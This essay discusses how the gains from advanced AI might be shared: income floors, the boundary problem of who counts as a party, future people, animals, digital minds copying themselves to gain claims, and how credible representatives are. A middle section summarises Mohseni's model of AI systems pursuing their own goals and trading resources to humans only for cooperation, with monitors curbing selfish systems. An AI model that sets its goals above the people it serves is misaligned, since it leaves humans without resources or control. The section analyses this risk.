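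Owners could fund an income floor without giving away a larger proportion of their income. If the owners of an economy 75 times the size of 2017's received all its income and gave away 6%, they could pay everyone $40,000 a year. But most of their donations would have to go to the floor, and today's donors spread theirs across universities, museums, medical research and many other causes.

### When more is always worth having

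The arguments so far work best for satiable values, such as wanting enough to eat, which a limited amount of resources can almost completely satisfy. With linear values, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. In the two-power model, two powers with linear values had nothing to gain from insuring each other.

Selfish values can be linear, not just those of altruists, who may always have another being to help. Forethought gives several examples. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or collect galaxies just to own them.

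Many people may also have values of both kinds. Suppose a woman gets logarithmic returns from spending on herself. After the first 100 units, she does better by putting the rest into a project whose value grows in proportion to its size, such as helping others, building shrines or collecting galaxies. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. The table compares her with people whose utility is purely logarithmic or purely linear. It shows how much more each would gain from 90% of the total than from half, if they began with half a unit.

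| Total to divide | Logarithmic | Linear | Quasilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 145% more | 240% more | 145% more |
| 100 units | 13% more | 81% more | 13% more |
| 1,000 units | 9% more | 80% more | 43% more |
| 1,000,000 units | 4% more | 80% more | 80% more |

As the total grows, the woman at first cares less about her exact share and then cares more again. At a million units she is as hard to satisfy as someone with linear utility. Drexler's argument would therefore hold for her in a moderate expansion but not an enormous one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go toward satisfying the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

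This also affects when she should bargain. Forethought suggests that if parties applied Nash's solution now, people like her might be largely satisfied with a supply of the goods whose value to them falls quickly as they get more. Once they were very rich, they would value further resources in proportion to their amount. People bargaining today may seem easy to please because none of them has ever had enough to reach any linear part of their preferences, and nobody knows how many of them have one.

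### Rank and power

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, are valuable because other people have less of them. If two collectors each want the largest art installation in the galaxy, a thousandfold increase in resources lets both build bigger installations, but still only one of them can have the largest.

Drexler thinks growth can ease this problem by leaving relative wealth unchanged. Billionaires could remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. If everyone's wealth grows in proportion, nobody loses rank, so people who care about rank have less reason to object. However, this favours whoever is ahead now, and a state that expects to overtake the US would see proportional growth as a defeat.

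People who are far from rich also like having what others can't. According to *What Will Be Scarce?*, Imas and Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get it. Because the group was chosen at random, having the product was no sign of status. The result suggests that plenty of goods for everyone won't satisfy every kind of demand, though an experiment with consumer products can't show whether anyone would risk a war for exclusivity.

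A floor would have the same limitation. If the economy were 1,000 times as large as in 2017 and the population stayed the same, average income would be about $11 million a year at market exchange rates. Someone with an income of $40,000 would be comfortable by today's standards but would receive less than 0.4% of the average.

Power over other people is a more serious difficulty, as Drexler acknowledges. In the example with 1,000 units, the actor with 100 units is 200 times richer than before, but it faces a rival with nine times its resources. If that is enough for the rival to conquer it, even an actor with completely satiable tastes would have a strong reason to insist on 50% instead of 10%, because it might need the extra resources to protect what it has.

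Drexler's answer is that systems that can only defend could keep unequal actors secure. States often build weapons for defence that look like preparations for attack, and their rivals respond in kind. Purely defensive systems would let them avoid this. Drexler considers such stability technically realistic. The rest of his argument depends on it, but he leaves the case for it to further work. If offence turned out to be easier than defence, more resources would mean more weapons, and the parties would care about their shares as much as ever.

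### When values conflict

Bostrom and colleagues make the case for epsilon-magnanimity only for satiable values that have a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with stronger values only for resources. Many disagreements don't meet these conditions. For example, most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs that some people value highly, and they would not lift the ban just because the drugs became cheap.

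People now agree widely about goods such as health, wealth and autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this agreement may not last, because it depends on those goods being useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfying people's wishes matters can both support a hospital. With far greater powers, the first might want to create blissful beings with hardly any wishes, which the second could regard as nearly worthless. Their plans may move further apart as they become able to shape the future more precisely.

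Abundance can still help when people want different resources. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly all it wanted, even if the minority began with very little bargaining power.

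Such deals are much harder between two groups with linear values. The groups would need what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, something that serves both at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other. For example, two groups that each care most about worshipping their own god may find no activity that serves both, though either could probably reach a deal with environmentalists.

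In a rich world, a small share of resources can do great harm as well as great good. A party could threaten to do something its rival finds terrible, such as mistreating huge numbers of animals, unless the rival gives up resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that carrying out such threats uses 1% of all resources. If good and bad outcomes count equally, this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, the future as a whole is worse than nothing. The parties would need to know each other's values quite well to know which threats to rule out.

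### A floor for everyone and a contest for the rest

A floor is an amount that everyone is guaranteed, and the remainder is everything above it. The argument that abundance makes exact preferences unimportant is much stronger for the floor. In an economy 1,000 times as large as in 2017, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take less than 0.4% of output. A party with linear values would therefore give up less than 0.4% of what it could otherwise have, while billions of people would gain security they value enormously. The parties could agree on this floor without comparing star systems or settling a moral theory. A payment in money could still fail if rich buyers bid up the price of land, so the parties might prefer to guarantee housing, food and medical care directly.

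More than 99% of output would remain to be divided. Disputes over rank, and between linear values or incompatible moral views, would mostly be about this remainder, and a good compromise would depend on exactly what people wanted. But some procedures for dividing it may be easier to agree on early. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people may be more willing to commit to a widely accepted process of reflection before they see where it leads.

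One risk is that owners may offer the floor only in exchange for people's claims on the remainder. Someone with quasilinear preferences might gladly accept $40,000 a year today and sign away every other claim, then later find that she wants much more. This would repeat the Russian voucher problem, though with better payments. An agreement on a floor could avoid this by stating that people who accept it keep whatever claim they have on the rest.

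Somebody must also provide the floor, because a larger economy doesn't by itself give an income to people who have neither work nor property. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that AGI could produce immense output while taking many people's jobs, so that those with little savings could no longer support themselves.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to produce ever-increasing inequality, and they see no obvious solution. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They say a shortage of workers probably limited this in the past, since extra hammers are worth less when there aren't enough people to use them. AI that could do all the work would remove that limit.

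Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to make at least minimal generosity likely. Many actors with different values could share power, or the most powerful actor could be generous. Suppose each potential provider has a 10% chance of caring nothing about the floor. If one actor controls everything, there is a 10% chance that nobody funds it. If five actors each control a fifth of an economy 1,000 times as large as 2017's, any one of them could fund the whole floor with about 2% of its output. If their attitudes were independent, the chance that none of them cared would be 0.001%.

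In practice their attitudes would not be independent, since the leaders of rival companies and states may share a culture and similar incentives. Five actors who all care a little may also each wait for another to pay. An agreement made in advance would therefore be useful even among parties with some goodwill, because it could fix what each owes.

They would also have to agree on how many people the floor covers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds, if they come to exist, might be able to copy themselves very quickly. If the number of claimants doubled as often as the economy did, the floor would take the same share of output however much the economy grew.

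## Who counts as a party

An agreement that guarantees a minimum to everyone has to define "everyone". A bargain needs some parties because they can block it by refusing to sign. Other people have a moral claim to a share, whether or not it needs their consent. For advanced AI, these two groups are very different.

### The power to block and the claim to a share

The US and China can each block a deal, because either could carry on racing. A leading AI company can probably block one too, unless its government overrules it. Investors acting together could block a deal by withholding their money, but a single investor usually can't, because somebody else will invest instead.

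In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) proves a version of this point for groups that supply something an AI depends on. Suppose a company could produce 100 units of benefits, but only with a certain kind of chip. If one country makes the chips and both sides value units linearly, an equal division gives the company and the country 50 each. If two countries make identical chips, they undercut each other until the one that sells gets no more than it would have had without a deal. If the two countries bargained together, they could again get 50 units between them.

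Most people have nothing they could withhold in a bargain over advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligence that might destroy humanity, she shares the risk. They argue that, in fairness, she should therefore get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

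They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for a risk as well as for actual harm. This matters most when compensation afterwards would be impossible, for instance because the victims would be dead. If each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 had asked for $10,000 in advance to accept the risk, the total would have been $76 trillion, almost as much as the world produced in 2017. A share of future gains is more affordable, but nobody would receive it if the AI killed everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that developers who pay for the risks they impose, but earn nothing for the wider benefits they create, might give up projects worth the risk.

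Compensation would give the girl a share but no say in whether to take the risk. If everyone exposed to the risk had a veto, any one of about 8 billion people could stop the project.

People affected by AI systems already in use can also lack a say in them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes a system's shareholders, such as its developers and users, from its stakeholders, the people whose lives it affects. When police forces use AI trained on biased arrest records to predict crime, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system.

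### Why a group cannot vote on its own membership

Before people could vote on who should have a say in an AI agreement, someone would have to decide who could vote, and a vote on that question would need voters of its own. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected it. In 1983 Frederick Whelan concluded that democracy could not solve it, because a democratic decision presupposes a group entitled to make it.

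Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem. A referendum on its future could include only its own residents, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. An Irish nationalist and a Unionist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about which vote would count.

Existing borders don't settle who counts as a party when a decision affects people outside them. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on which of two sites to use for a nuclear weapons test. Fallout from one would harm only Americans, and fallout from the other only Mexicans. American voters choose the site near Mexico, and if only Americans are entitled to vote, the decision is perfectly democratic. Voters in a country with advanced AI could similarly approve a dangerous project whose profits would stay at home.

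The all-affected principle avoids this result by giving a say to everyone whom a decision affects. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the idea back at least to a rule of Roman private law that what touches all must be approved by all. The principle fits many people's intuitions. Arrhenius observes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is none of Icelanders' business, but that the hair spray Waco's teachers use does concern Icelanders if it damages the ozone layer.

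Taken literally, the principle requires a different group of voters for every decision, which is impossible in practice. Arrhenius replies that it can still serve as an ideal for judging institutions. A utilitarian can similarly believe that actions should maximise wellbeing without trying to calculate the effects of each one.

### Why it is hard to say who a decision affects

The principle has a problem even as an ideal, because who a decision affects can depend on what people decide. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) describes a choice in which one option would change only one person's situation and the other only another's. Suppose an international body can use its AI to look for a malaria vaccine or a hardier kind of wheat, but not both. The vaccine would change the lives of people in malarial regions, and the wheat would change the lives of farmers elsewhere.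 If only those whose lives actually change may vote, nobody can tell who the voters are until after the vote.

The obvious solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. The body could use its AI for countless things, so this would include nearly everyone in the world. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted this conclusion in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), arguing that, in principle, nearly everyone on Earth should be able to vote on nearly every decision made anywhere.

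Goodin agreed that this would be wildly impractical, and suggested looking for the closest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz objects that the principle gives no guidance on which arrangement is closest. If the whole world can't make a decision, a state isn't necessarily a better choice than a town, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one. People adopted the principle to help them draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries.

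Including too many people can also do harm. Goodin thought that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that they often vote out of prejudice or a wish to interfere in other people's lives. He considers a decision that matters to 1,000 people but in which another million can also vote. If just 50.1% of the million voted one way, they would outvote a unanimous 1,000. Random votes wouldn't cancel out completely either. If each of the million tossed a coin, a unanimous 1,000 would still lose about 16% of the time.

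One response, which Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*, is to weight each person's vote on a decision in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests. People would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they have at stake. Another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they like. Nobody has to measure what is at stake, because people save their votes for the decisions they care about.

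Some theorists reject the principle altogether. One alternative gives a say to everyone a government can compel to obey its laws. It would leave out the girl in Azerbaijan if American law let American companies take the risk, since she isn't subject to that law. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only those capable of acting as political agents can have a vote, and that we should ask, rather than who decides, what a group may permissibly do. On that view, companies could bargain among themselves as long as they didn't endanger outsiders. This is attractive where the companies can avoid the danger, but it leaves open what to do if no one can build superintelligence without some risk to everybody.

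Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that we need to settle three questions together: who decides, where the decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. This makes the boundary problem more manageable for decisions about AI. An extinction risk threatens everyone, so almost any version of the all-affected principle strongly supports giving everyone some say over it. The case for giving everyone a say over how one country spends its share of the gains is much weaker. Lagerspetz notes that even supporters of a world government would give it only a few global issues to decide.

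People may also gain some protection before they gain a vote. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that as national democracies developed, limits on the ruler's arbitrary power came much earlier than equal voting. An AI agreement could likewise restrict what companies and states may do to everyone else long before anybody organised a global vote.

### People who may never exist

All of these rules are hard to apply to people not yet born. Lagerspetz excludes them from the all-affected principle because they can't take part in today's decisions or authorise anyone to act for them. He accepts that having someone represent their interests might improve the decision, but he doesn't think unborn people have a right to participate.

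*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) emphasises what could happen if nobody counts future people as parties. The Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. An AI that served only the present generation might use up resources and leave later generations with the damage.

Counting future people raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who exists in the future depends on which couples meet and when they conceive children. An agreement that changed people's incomes, jobs and homes would change both. After a century or two, the world might contain almost none of the people who would have existed without it.

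Suppose a generous agreement would lead to 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 80, and a selfish one would lead to 10 billion different people, each with a wellbeing of 40. The people who exist under the selfish agreement have lives worth living and would never have existed under the generous one. It is therefore hard to say that choosing the selfish agreement made any of them worse off, even though it seems to have harmed them.

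Nash's solution compares what each party gets from an agreement with what it would get without one. This makes it hard to apply to someone who exists only because of the agreement, and who therefore has no disagreement point. Setting that point at zero would assume that never existing is equivalent to a life with zero wellbeing, which is disputed.

Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle favours the generous agreement in the example, but it does not apply if the selfish agreement would lead to 30 billion people instead of 10 billion. Total wellbeing would then be 1,200 billion under the selfish agreement and 800 billion under the generous one, although average wellbeing would be half as high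 under the selfish agreement. To choose, the parties would need a view about whether creating more happy people makes the world better.

The parties can avoid part of the problem by making promises to whoever is alive at a certain time. A safety standard for cots protects children whose parents haven't yet met, and an agreement could likewise guarantee a minimum income to people alive in 2150. If someone broke the promise, those people could reasonably object, even if they owed their existence to the agreement. But such a promise doesn't settle how many people there should be.

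It also does not settle what kind of people there should be. Baum considers posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer quite human. The initial choice of whose wishes an AI counts would help determine whether posthumans ever exist. Most Americans in one poll opposed several kinds of enhancement, so posthumans might never exist if the AI counted only the wishes of people alive today. If it also counted the wishes of possible posthumans, those wishes might help bring them into existence.

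### Animals

The non-identity problem isn't an obstacle to counting animals that already exist. They can't negotiate or refuse to sign, and their claim rests on their ability to suffer. How far that ability extends is uncertain. Baum notes that sentience seems to decline gradually across the animal kingdom, and that the research on fish is inconclusive.

The choice could have large practical effects. Robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learned their values only from people, they might continue the cruelties of factory farming, or make them worse by replacing farm workers who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also took the animals' interests into account might find kinder methods that produced just as much food. If they found none, they might produce less food or, in an extreme case, set the animals free.

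Equal shares make little sense for animals, because they have no use for an income. An agreement could instead forbid certain kinds of treatment or reserve land for wild animals. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give animals' interests relative to people's.

### AI systems as parties

AI systems might have a moral claim if they can suffer or have other interests that matter. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers could create such systems without meaning to, since training often involves running large numbers of agents and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be before it can feel anything. An AI has no face or voice that naturally shows distress. It may have unfamiliar interests, so treatment that would be cruel to an animal might do it no harm.

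An AI system could also become a party because it has the power to block a deal, whether or not it has any moral claim. The girl in Azerbaijan, by contrast, has a claim but no power. Mohseni studies this possibility, taking no position on whether AI systems have inner lives and treating their preferences as a summary of what they reliably do.

In the model, humans and a population of AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes resources more productive for people, so they need fewer of them to live as well as they did before AI. If each unit becomes five times as productive, people need 20% of the total. The AI systems pursue their own goal and, at first, do not care about people. They give people resources only in return for cooperation.

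Suppose the AI systems could produce 70% as much without people as with them. They would then be willing to give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep people's cooperation, which could leave people better off than before AI. If they could produce 90% as much without people, they would give up no more than 10%, and people would be worse off. This assumes that 20% of the resources is enough to sustain the work the AI systems rely on. People may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if it failed. That could be less than they had before AI if the systems could take their land or energy.

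Once AI systems no longer need people, the only leverage people have left is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. In this example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 20% of what the systems could otherwise produce. If people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI systems care enough about them. In Mohseni's model, the minimum weight the systems must give to human wellbeing rises from about 76% to 97% as their capability rises from 10 to 100 in the model's units. The exact figures depend on how the model measures the two sides' payoffs, so the trend matters more.

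Care for people would also have to survive competition among AI systems. Mohseni assumes that systems that keep more resources spread faster. If caring systems leave 20% of their resources to people, selfish systems will spread unless monitors take away at least 20% of the selfish systems' resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the selfish systems would have to take at least 40% from each one they catch.

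Mohseni assumes that as AI systems become more capable, they depend less on people, bargain more strongly and do more damage if bargaining fails, while people's ability to harm them shrinks in comparison. The model therefore doesn't show that AI systems will stop needing people, and they may not if new kinds of work for people keep appearing. The conclusion that nearly perfect care is necessary also assumes goals that can always use more resources. AI systems with limited goals might leave people alone and give up little by doing so.

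If AI systems remain tools, people will be bargaining with whoever controls them rather than with the AI systems themselves, and the outcome will depend on how much those controllers care about everyone else. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, which would make them legal parties. Mohseni thinks this would support peaceful trade only as long as AI systems gained more from continuing to trade than from breaking their agreements.

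### When claimants can multiply

Dividing benefits equally per head seems to avoid many arguments about who deserves what, but it works only if the parties can agree on the number of heads and nobody can easily change it.

Suppose an agreement sets aside $320 trillion a year for 8 billion people, or $40,000 each. If the number of claimants rises tenfold, each gets $4,000. If the agreement instead guarantees each claimant $40,000, the cost rises to $3,200 trillion. Human populations grow slowly enough to give governments time to adjust, but digital minds could multiply much faster.

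Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 50 people and share 100 units equally per head, so each country gets 50. B then creates 900 digital minds that qualify for a share, using 0.01 units to create each one. B now has 950 of the 1,000 claimants, so it gets 95 units, or 86 after subtracting the 9 it used to create the digital minds, and A gets 5.

A would do the same if it could. If each country keeps adding copies until another would use more units than it brought in, each ends up with 2,500 claimants. Each country again gets 50 units but has used 24.5 on copying, so almost half of the total has gone into creating claimants who each get only 0.02 units. If each copy took fewer units to make, the countries would make more copies and waste about as much.

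Votes raise the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues say that a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people gain votes by paying for copies that share their views. If AI systems had the same moral status as people, it would also be hard to justify excluding them just because they might outnumber people. Baum compares such an exclusion to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

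Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to limit copying. One is to require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough to support it. In the example, B's first copy would bring it about 0.5 units, so having to set aside 1 unit would remove the incentive. The other is to make a new mind share its creator's vote. An agreement could divide claims to resources in the same way, so a person who made nine copies would have one tenth of a claim, as would each copy.

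Sharing claims removes the reward for copying, but it can be unfair to those who receive smaller claims. If the same rule applied to human children, two parents with four children would eventually leave each child half a claim, while an only child would inherit two. Both rules also require someone to count the digital minds running on each country's computers, and a country could easily conceal some of those minds.

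Parties could manipulate the count in worse ways. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people who wanted to influence an AI that follows society's values might try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. A fixed list of people alive on a certain date would remove the reward for creating claimants, but it would exclude everyone born later.

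### What designers must choose first

Some people hope to avoid these disputes by building an AI that works out what society wants. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, an AI would act on what humanity would want after much more thought. In his 2020 article, Baum argues that designers must first decide who has standing, how to measure what each of those individuals wants, and how to aggregate the results into one decision.

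Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because they would have to give it a procedure for making them. The AI could later revise the list of who counts, but whoever was on the original list would influence the revision. Baum points out that men had to vote to give American women the vote.

Even when everyone agrees on who counts, the way their preferences are measured can change what an AI does. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her behaviour would also drive fast, while one that asked for her opinion might save energy. Studies of how much people value the future have produced annual discount rates from −6%, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all. An AI that used one of these methods might save most of its resources for later generations, while an AI that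 used another might spend everything now. Designers would also have to choose who estimates what animals and future people want.

Aggregation can fail even with perfect measurements. Suppose three regions of equal size are deciding how to use a joint fund and rank the options as follows.

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Cash payments | Medical research | Savings |
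| South | Medical research | Savings | Cash payments |
| East | Savings | Cash payments | Medical research |

Two of the three regions prefer cash to research, two prefer research to savings, and two prefer savings to cash. Whichever option the fund chooses, a majority would rather have another one. If the regions vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result. The mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

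Weighing how strongly each region feels could break the deadlock, but designers would need a way to compare those feelings across regions. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person believes that nobody may ever own a star and another believes that people may always keep whatever they collect, an AI that gave both views infinite weight would have no way to choose between them.

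Baum thinks these problems weaken the case for having an AI follow society's views and strengthen the case for giving it a particular ethical theory. But he acknowledges that designers who choose a theory still have to decide whom it covers. If they build an AI to maximise welfare, for instance, they have to decide whether to include the welfare of animals, future people and the AI's own copies.

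## What makes a representative credible

Someone can count as a party and still have no one to speak for them. The US and China can send negotiators to talks about AI's benefits, but the girl in Azerbaijan, the grandchildren she may have and most of the world's farmers would have to depend on someone else. A credible representative needs the party's authorisation, knowledge of what it wants, accountability to it and the power to commit it to an agreement.

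Few representatives meet all four conditions. An aid worker may know what people in a refugee camp need without having their permission to speak for them, while a president elected by millions may be unable to get a deal through the legislature. The two sides of a bargain also care about different conditions. The party being represented needs someone who knows what it wants and answers to it. The other side mainly needs to know that the deal will hold, and may even prefer a badly informed representative.

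### Standing for people and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* set the terms of the modern debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin treated authorisation and accountability as formal matters. Authorisation concerns whether a representative holds her position legitimately, and accountability concerns whether people can remove her from it, but neither determines how well she does the job.

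Pitkin also separated standing for people from acting for them. A representative can stand for people by resembling them or by serving as a symbol, as a monarch does. She acts for them by promoting their interests. A teenager invited to address an AI summit stands for young people, but she does little for their interests if she can't influence the result. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like.

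The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that resemblance can still help when a group distrusts outsiders, or when its members haven't yet worked out what they want. A representative who shares their experiences may be better at guessing how they would respond to new questions, and AI will raise many. But nobody alive today has shared the experiences of people in 2300, so those people can't have a representative of this kind.

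The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld gave a much simpler account in 2006, in which a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. On this view, a dictator's envoy can sign a treaty because other governments accept that he speaks for his country, even if its people had no say in choosing him.

Rehfeld's account describes how people come to represent others, but leaves open whether those others should trust them. In talks about AI, the audience might consist mostly of leading companies and powerful governments, which could accept whichever spokesperson asked for the least. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can even turn people into representatives without their knowledge or against their will, for instance by treating what they say as the view of their whole group. She distinguishes this from authorisation, which someone has to grant.

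### Why a representative may serve herself

The principal-agent problem is economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone to act faithfully on another's behalf. The principal is the party being represented, and the agent is its representative. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, has some freedom to decide, and may not be loyal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, traces the classic treatment to a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling about company managers.

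Suppose a country pays its negotiator 1% of whatever she wins for it. The other side asks her to settle for 10 units less, and hints at a well-paid job afterwards that is worth 0.2 units to her. She would lose 0.1 units of pay and gain 0.2, so she accepts, and her country loses 10. The country could prevent this by paying her more than 2% of the winnings, or by watching her closely enough to punish her.

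It could also look for a negotiator who already has her own reasons for doing what it wants, and who would turn the job down if she didn't. Mansbridge calls this the selection model. Such a negotiator needs much less monitoring and punishment, so accountability mostly means that she explains her actions and answers questions about them.

Selection looks attractive for people who can't monitor or punish an agent, such as those not yet born. But someone else has to select the agent for them, and may choose one who suits present interests. The legal idea of agency doesn't help either. As Kolt describes it, the principal must agree that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and people who don't exist can't agree to anything or control anyone.

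### Negotiating abroad and at home

Even a loyal negotiator may be unable to deliver what she promises. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares international talks to a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, officials, party figures and interest groups sit at the other. If a leader ignores the people at home, they may reject the deal or she may lose office.

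A win-set is Putnam's term for the set of agreements that people at home would approve. Two countries can agree only on something that lies in both their win-sets. Approval may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate majority that a US treaty requires, but Putnam includes anything the deal needs to take effect. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and trade unions refuse to cooperate, the deal has failed at home. Companies that own most of a country's AI chips could similarly block their government's promise to share them.

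Suppose the US and China are dividing 10,000 units. American legislators will approve any deal that gives the US at least 4,500, and the Chinese leadership will approve any that gives China at least 3,000. The negotiators can settle on any American share between 4,500 and 7,000. If US approval then requires a larger majority, and the extra legislators insist on at least 6,000, the most China can get falls from 5,500 to 4,000. If they insist on 7,500, no deal is possible, even if both countries would much prefer an even split to a race.

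Voters or legislators who are hard to satisfy can help a negotiator get better terms. During talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is dangerous when both sides need approval at home. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but all were rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

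Putnam distinguishes between a government choosing to break a promise and being unable to keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing some imports for tariffs, but Congress refused to approve the change. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon. Other governments may find it hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and a leader who has changed his mind can blame his parliament.

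Countries can sometimes reach a deal despite divisions at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam argues that they could agree only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and used that pressure to win the argument at home.

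### Promises that a successor would have to keep

In Putnam's basic model, people at home approve a deal once. But a promise about resources that don't yet exist needs their support again whenever power changes hands, because a later government will control the resources.

Carter's oil promise was a mild case of this. He decided to raise prices in stages, reaching world levels only in October 1981, after the next presidential election. The promise was safe because Ronald Reagan, who won that election, also opposed the price controls, and he ended them within days of taking office. A promise to share AI's gains is much less likely to suit a successor who has just won control of most of them.

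If five successive governments would have to honour such a promise, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the promise has a 59% chance of surviving. With ten governments, the chance is 35%. In the two-power model with even odds and logarithmic utility, an equal split that is certain to hold is worth 5,000 units to each side. If the winner's promise has a 59% chance of surviving, and breaking it leaves the loser with 1 unit, the deal is worth about 1,000 units to each. With a 35% chance, it is worth about 390.

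Both figures are well above 100, the value of the race without a deal, so even a doubtful promise is worth having between two cautious powers. But 90% is probably too optimistic for a government that has just won everything. A present government can help by acting before its successors take office. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the Bonn agreement irreversibly, more than six months before Carter acted on oil. A country could hand over some assets now, such as chips or shares in AI companies. To break the deal, its successors would then have to take those assets back instead of just failing to pay.

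### How real representatives measure up

Each representative in the table claimed to act for a group of people or had the job of doing so. The ratings are rough judgements about the representative's relationship with that group.

| Representative | Authorised? | Knows what they want? | Answers to them? | Can bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: the US at Bonn in 1978, for Americans | Yes, through elections | Partly | Yes, at the next election | Partly, if it keeps support at home |
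| Company board: OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023, for humanity | No | Very little | No | No |
| International body: the IMF, for people in its member states | Indirectly, through governments | Partly | Indirectly, through governments | Partly, if people cooperate |
| Campaign group: Protect the Future, for future Hungarians | No | Only their basic needs | No | No |
| Citizens' assembly: British Columbia, for the province's residents | Partly | Fairly well | Weakly | No |

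A typical company board would score much higher in the table as a representative of its shareholders, who elect it and mostly want their shares to be worth more. OpenAI's board had a different task, because the non-profit that controlled the company said its duty was to humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board couldn't enforce its decision within its own company, so it was even less able to commit humanity to anything.

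International bodies answer mainly to the governments that own and fund them. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to hold such bodies to account, including supervision, control of their budgets, courts and damage to their reputations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the World Bank and the IMF as examples of bodies that states supervise. Someone who loses a job under an IMF programme has to rely on her government to object.

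Campaign groups often have energy and expertise but no mandate. They can't commit the people they speak for, though they can sometimes help hold the other side to an agreement. The Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009* (2009) recounts that Protect the Future, a civic group, drafted a bill in 2001 for an official who would defend people not yet born. The bill failed, but six years later all five parties in parliament agreed to create the post. The group announced their agreement to the press straight after the round-table talks, which made it hard for any party to back out.

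The government of British Columbia asked an assembly of citizens, chosen largely by lot, to design a new voting system. Members of such an assembly resemble the public more closely than politicians do, and they have time to study the question. But other citizens can't vote them out, and can still reject their advice. In a 2005 referendum, about 58% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60% it needed.

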